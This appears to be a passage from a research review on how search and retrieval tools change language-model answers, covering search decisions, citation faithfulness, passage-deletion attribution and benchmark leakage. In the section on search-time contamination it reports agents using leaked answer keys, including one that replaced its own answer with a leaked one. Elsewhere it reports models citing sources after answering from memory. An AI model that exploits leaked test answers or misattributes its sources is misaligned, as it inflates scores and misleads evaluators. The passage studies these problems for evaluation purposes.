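To find out how much agents discover, researchers could first ask the model each question many times without search. They could then compare agents that found the document with agents that didn't, using only the questions the model never answered correctly. This would remove most of the cases in which a correct guess led the agent to the document.

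### Whether models search when they need to

Many models can also decide whether to search. A search can at best confirm an answer the model already knows, and a model that doesn't search when it lacks the answer gets nothing from the tool.

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, compared models' decisions about whether to use a tool with whether the tool would have helped. They tested seven models on six tasks, three with web search and three with a calculator. Each model answered once without the tool, once when required to use it, and once when free to choose.

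They define two quantities for each question. A model has a true need for the tool if its score without it is below an acceptable level. The tool's true utility is the change in score when the model uses it:

utility = score with tool − score without tool

Perceived need is whether the model reports that it needs help, and perceived utility is whether it calls the tool. A model that already scores full marks has no true need, so the tool can only lower its score or leave it unchanged.

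In one task, the models described 500 people, places and other things taken from real conversations with ChatGPT. The table shows average scores for factual accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column takes the better of the first two results for each question.

| Model | Never searches | Always searches | Chooses | Share searched when choosing | Better result in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
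| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 30% | 0.81 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0% | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 100% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 32% | 0.94 |

Mistral never searched, although searching would have raised its score by 0.13, while Llama searched every time. GPT-OSS-120B mostly searched when it said it needed help, but GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after saying it didn't need help.

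GPT-OSS-120B needed search on 350 of the 500 questions. Searching on every question improved its results on 44% of those 350 and worsened them on 32% of the other 150, which it already answered well. Wu and colleagues conclude that models do not reliably judge when a tool is necessary or beneficial.

Some of this pattern could be chance, because sorting questions by a single run can make even a useless tool appear to help the bad answers and harm the good ones. Picking the better of two results for each question also raises the average, even when the tool has no effect. Chance is most likely to matter for GPT-5.5, which ran at temperature 1 and gained only 0.01 on average from always searching. Repeating each condition would show how much of GPT-5.5's apparent 0.09 gain from always picking the better result is real.

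Wu and colleagues also trained small classifiers to predict true need from a model's internal activations, and for most models these were more accurate than the model's own report. When GPT-OSS-120B followed its classifier, its score on this task rose from 0.72 to 0.76, but it searched on 72% of the questions instead of 30%, and searching on every question also gave 0.76. In a fairer comparison, with searches fixed at 40% of the questions, Qwen3-30B-IT, another of the models, scored 0.78 using the classifier and 0.74 using its own choices.

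Models can make better choices about when to search if the difference between known and unknown facts is obvious. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about widely known facts and 200 about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' training. They tested five commercial products with their own search tools. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90 to 92% of the news questions but only 1% of the questions about widely known facts.

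Part of this came from the questions' wording. About 58% of the news questions contained a year, a word such as "recent" or another time cue, compared with one of the 200 general questions. The two models searched on 98 to 99% of the news questions with a time cue and 77 to 82% of those without one. They were therefore not just reacting to these cues, although other features of the questions may have helped them.

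The study is small, and Pathirage and Srijomkwan describe several flaws in it. They could not tell when Gemini 2.5 Flash searched, they did not verify the measure for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the instructions differed between products. Some of the news questions were guessable, since models that chose to answer them without searching were right 69 to 79% of the time.

Mistral Small, another of the products, searched on only 39 of 191 news questions and answered 38 of those correctly. On the 152 where it didn't search, it chose "not enough information" 90 times. Its accuracy on the news questions was 39% without the search tool and 42% with it. This small difference doesn't show that the tool had little to offer, because the model seldom used it.

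## Can citations and activity logs show where an answer came from?

Many systems with a retrieval tool cite sources in their answers, and the software around them can log every query, search result and opened page. People can use these records without running the model again, but they often fail to distinguish three claims: that the cited source supports the answer, that the model read the source, and that the answer depended on it.

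Suppose a search agent answers the Pennington question with 2018 and cites a page from the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Anyone can open the page to check whether it supports the answer, and the log can show that the page entered the model's context. But to tell whether retrieval supplied the answer, we need to know whether the model would have answered differently without the page, and neither check shows this.

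Even the two easier claims need care. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found that working links to relevant pages can hide factual errors in the reports that deep research agents write after long searches. Pagadala and colleagues found that agents often don't open the pages in their search results, so a log that lists a page there doesn't show that the agent opened it. The attempts to trace search queries showed that the place where a phrase first appears in a log doesn't establish where it came from.

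### Citations added after the fact

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. It contrasts this with post-rationalisation, in which a model answers from memory and then picks a matching retrieved document to cite. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model might recall Berlin and cite a document that gives the same answer. The citation would be correct, and it would look the same if the model had taken the answer from the document.

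To detect this, Wallat and colleagues planted phrases in the wrong documents. They first had Command R+, a model designed to answer with citations, answer questions from Natural Questions using five retrieved passages. They then copied a few words from one of its cited statements to the end of a passage that did not support the statement, and asked again. When the model repeated the statement, it cited the altered passage 57% of the time if the passage was relevant but previously uncited, and 12% of the time if it was random.

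Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and three search agents that other researchers had trained from it. In one example, Qwen correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. Qwen gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article was still in its context.

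Khan and Bhuyan also ran the same context without the planted words, a control that the original test lacked. In one version of the test, they planted words in passages that the answer already cited for a different sentence. Qwen cited those passages at least once in 79 to 90% of its new answers. Without the planted words, it cited them every time, because they had been chosen from passages it already cited. The high rate is therefore not by itself evidence of post-rationalisation.

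In the main version, they planted the words in retrieved passages that the model had not cited, so the control rate was zero. Qwen moved its citation to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three question sets that use Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set that uses other web pages. None of the three search agents did detectably better. Their training rewarded correct answers, and an agent could earn the full reward while citing the wrong passage. The agents all received the same five passages in this test, so they might cite differently when they run their own searches.

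These results show that a citation can follow matching words instead of the true source, but not that the answer came from memory. Qwen may well have taken the name of the actor who played the Joker from the article about Ledger, then attached the wrong citation number. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the planted words were in the altered passage, so a model that cited it may have been following the instruction to answer from the passages. The 14% therefore doesn't measure how many answers the model could have given without the passages.

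### Removing the passage

A more direct test is to delete a passage and measure how much the probability of the original answer changes. An early method of this kind is Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*. They distinguish corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which finds sources that caused the model to make it. Their method measures contribution in four steps:

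1. Split the context into parts, usually sentences.
2. Create a number of shortened contexts, typically 32, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half.
3. For each shortened context, compute the probability p that the model would generate the original statement, and convert it to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)).
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from the sentences present, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. Each sentence's weight is its score.

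Removing one sentence at a time takes one run per sentence. Removing random groups of sentences takes far fewer runs, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

Removing a passage can give a misleading result when several passages contain the same fact, or when the model already knows the fact. The table gives invented probabilities of a correct answer to three questions. For each question, the search returned two passages that both contain the answer.

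| Passages in context | Last week's accession number | Pennington's induction year | Capital of Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 90% | 90% | 99% |
| Only the first | 90% | 90% | 99% |
| Only the second | 90% | 90% | 99% |
| Neither | 0% | 40% | 98% |

The model needs at least one of the two passages about the accession number to answer. Deleting only one changes nothing, so each appears to contribute nothing when tested alone. Removing passages at random helps because some of the shortened contexts lack both. Averaged over the four rows, the probability is 90% when the first passage is present and 45% when it is absent, so that passage's contribution is 45 percentage points.

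This fails as more passages repeat the number. With five such passages, on average only one shortened context in 32 lacks all of them, and each passage's average contribution falls below 6 points. Cohen-Wang and colleagues likewise expect their linear model to fail when many sources repeat the same information. Search engines often return several such pages, so researchers should remove them all together, as with overlapping tools.

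For the capital of Germany, deleting both passages lowers the probability of "Berlin" by only one point. The passages look irrelevant, even if the model copied "Berlin" from one of them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues warn that users may find this unintuitive. It is still the right result for judging whether retrieval supplied new knowledge, because the model could answer without the passages. Deletion measures what the model needed, which may differ from what it used for a given answer.

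Researchers can test whether a model uses a retrieved passage by altering the passage and checking whether the answer changes. When Fasolino altered all the retrieved passages, the model's answers usually matched the altered text, even though it could answer most of the questions without retrieval.

In the Pennington question, deleting both passages more than halves the probability of answering 2018. Cohen-Wang and colleagues count a source as relevant if removing it changes the probability by a factor of two. But the model still gives 2018 a 40% probability without the passages, so retrieval stabilised an answer it could already produce. The size of the drop alone doesn't show whether retrieval added knowledge or stabilised an answer, so researchers also need to report the probability left after they remove every passage containing the answer, which is the baseline for a single question.

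In longer answers, it can be hard to see that a sentence depends on a source, because the model may have already repeated the source's information. Suppose a model reads that a man was born in 1990, writes that in its answer, and then adds that he is 34. Deleting the source hardly affects the statement about his age, because the birth year is still in the answer. Similarly, a search agent may record what it has found many steps before it answers. To test whether it needed a page, researchers should block the page and run the whole search again.

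### When the tool finds the answer key

Test questions often end up on the web with their answers. An agent that searches during the test may find them, and its answer can then depend entirely on a page it should not have used. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, checked the sources logged by three Perplexity search agents for copies of the tests on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models. The agents retrieved a copy for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1.0 to 1.2% of those in SimpleQA, and 1.9 to 4.2% of the attempts at GPQA questions. In one log, an agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in a copy of the exam, and gave that instead.

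On Humanity's Last Exam, one agent scored over 10 points higher on questions for which it had found a copy, and another scored about 20 points higher. Those questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues repeated the test with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%, which confirms that the copies had helped. So few questions were affected that the copies raised the overall exam score by at most about half a point.

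Blocking one site does not remove every leak. The check also covered only web addresses containing a test's name, so it would have missed answers in papers or blogs. When Han and colleagues limited the search to pages from before each test's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell but stayed well above those without search. If the date filter worked, this suggests much of the gain came from legitimate pages.

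Date filters often don't work, though. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues tested them in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, using questions that asked a model to forecast events that had already happened. The filtered results still directly revealed the answer to 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. The model's Brier score (the average squared error of its forecasts, so lower is better) was 0.10 with the leaky pages and 0.24 without leaks. Always forecasting 50% on yes-or-no questions would score 0.25.

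If a search tool finds a leaked test answer that the model could not have produced alone, the tool has given it new knowledge, and neither repeated sampling nor removing the page would reveal anything wrong. But the gain does not carry over to ordinary use, because a person with a new question won't find an answer key online. Researchers have to check what the pages contain to detect such leaks.

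Finding a page that contains the answer does not always change an agent's result. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on six sets of medical questions. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without. Because it missed three questions without search, at most three of its correct answers in that comparison could have been gains from leaked pages.

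Leaks were most common on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Tongyi DeepResearch, an open search agent, found explicit answers to 507 of 2,089 questions (24%), compared with 1 to 8% on the other five sets. The agent scored 87.3% on MedMCQA, up from 72.5% without search. It answered about 95% of the leaked questions correctly, but also about 84.9% of the rest, so leaked answers probably account for only part of the 15-point gain.

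Wang and colleagues estimate that the score inflation is up to 4% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They appear to have compared the agent's overall score of 24.8% with its score of 20.8% on questions for which the search returned no suspicious web address. But a suspicious address often leads to nothing useful, and the two groups of questions may differ in difficulty. The agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most 2 points to its score, unless the check missed some.

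Rerunning the affected questions without the leaks gives a better estimate of how often the agents needed them. Anthropic found that a group of Claude Opus 4.6 agents had solved 11 BrowseComp questions in unintended ways. With the leaks removed, the agents still answered eight of the 11 correctly, and their score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. In the same check on Claude Sonnet 4.6, five of 11 answers remained correct. For both models' single-agent scores, Anthropic marked the flagged answers wrong without a rerun. This is a cautious way to report a score, but counting every flagged answer as wrong would overstate how often the agents needed the leaks.

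Logs help identify which runs to repeat. *Agent2World* (2025), which uses a search agent to help write simulation code, compared everything the agent retrieved with the reference solutions. It found no shared sequence of ten tokens in any of 50 tasks from two benchmarks. This is good evidence that the agent did not copy long stretches of code, but the check would miss a leaked answer of one or two words. Leaks can also include records of earlier agents solving the same questions, as in *Glasseek* (2026), which filters both the queries and the results.

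Reviewers can't always tell from a log whether an agent used leaked test answers. Under the audit rules in *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), they mark a run as contaminated only if they are certain that the agent used the test's answers, or a model trained on them, to produce its own. If the agent accessed this material but reviewers can't tell whether it used it, they put the run in a separate category for further review.

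### Screening transcripts for recalled details

A researcher can also search a transcript for signs that the model relied on memory. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents could rebuild parts of three published biological AI tools. The agents had training data and 12 hours on one graphics processor, but no web search. They received the full paper describing the tool in half of the attempts and only its abstract in the other half. Four agents each made three attempts at each tool in each condition, for 72 attempts in total.

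The full paper acts like a retrieved document here. The attempts with only the abstract may not show what an agent can do without it, because the agents may have read the paper during training. ProteinMPNN, a tool that designs protein sequences, dates from 2022, and its paper and code are public. The prompt also gave the paper's title with the abstract, which could help a model recall the rest. With only the abstract, Claude Opus 5 built versions that averaged 101% of the original tool's score.

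Giving the four agents the ProteinMPNN paper raised their average from 84.5% to 92.2% of the original score. Those 7.7 points measure what the full text added for agents that already had the abstract, general programming skill and possibly some memory of the paper. An agent that had never encountered the paper might have gained much more, just as passages helped the knowledgeless models more than the standard ones.

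To look for recall, Muthupandiyan and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the transcripts and flag details of the original tools that were not in the supplied material. It flagged 24 of the 72 attempts, seven as clear evidence of recall and 17 as suggestive. ProteinMPNN accounted for 17 of the 24 flagged attempts, which is consistent with its age and popularity.

The judge flagged apparent reliance on memory in 14 of the 36 attempts with the full paper and 10 of the 36 without it. We would expect less reliance on memory when the agent can look up the details. The difference could easily be chance, but the judge may also have mistaken details from the supplied paper for recalled ones, despite instructions to ignore them. That mistake is a harder explanation to apply to the 10 flags without the paper, although the agent could have arrived at the same design choices independently.

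Half of all the flags were for one agent, Qwen3.8-2.4T, and the judge rated all of Qwen's flags as only suggestive. Three of them concerned a tool whose code has never been public, and all three came from attempts with the full paper. On ProteinMPNN, Qwen had the lowest average scores of the four agents. A second check counted the tokens inside exact matches with the original code that were at least 25 tokens long, and it found almost no overlap in Qwen's code. The highest average overlap was 6.3%, for Claude Opus 5 with only the abstract. Like the identifier check, this check does not depend on a judge's opinion, but it misses remembered ideas that an agent writes in new code.

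Muthupandiyan and colleagues consider the evidence of memorisation moderate for ProteinMPNN and slight for the other two tools. They caution that the judge is a weaker model than the agents and could miss memorisation or flag it wrongly. Even a correct flag shows only that a memorised detail appeared in the transcript. The agent might have scored just as well without it, and another agent might use memorised details without writing anything the judge would detect.

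Researchers could test whether memory affected the result by changing an unusual setting in the supplied paper and seeing which value the agent uses. If the agent repeatedly used the original value, that would be strong evidence of memory, unless that value was an obvious choice. Researchers could also choose a tool published after the agents were trained, which would bring the attempts with only the abstract much closer to a true baseline.
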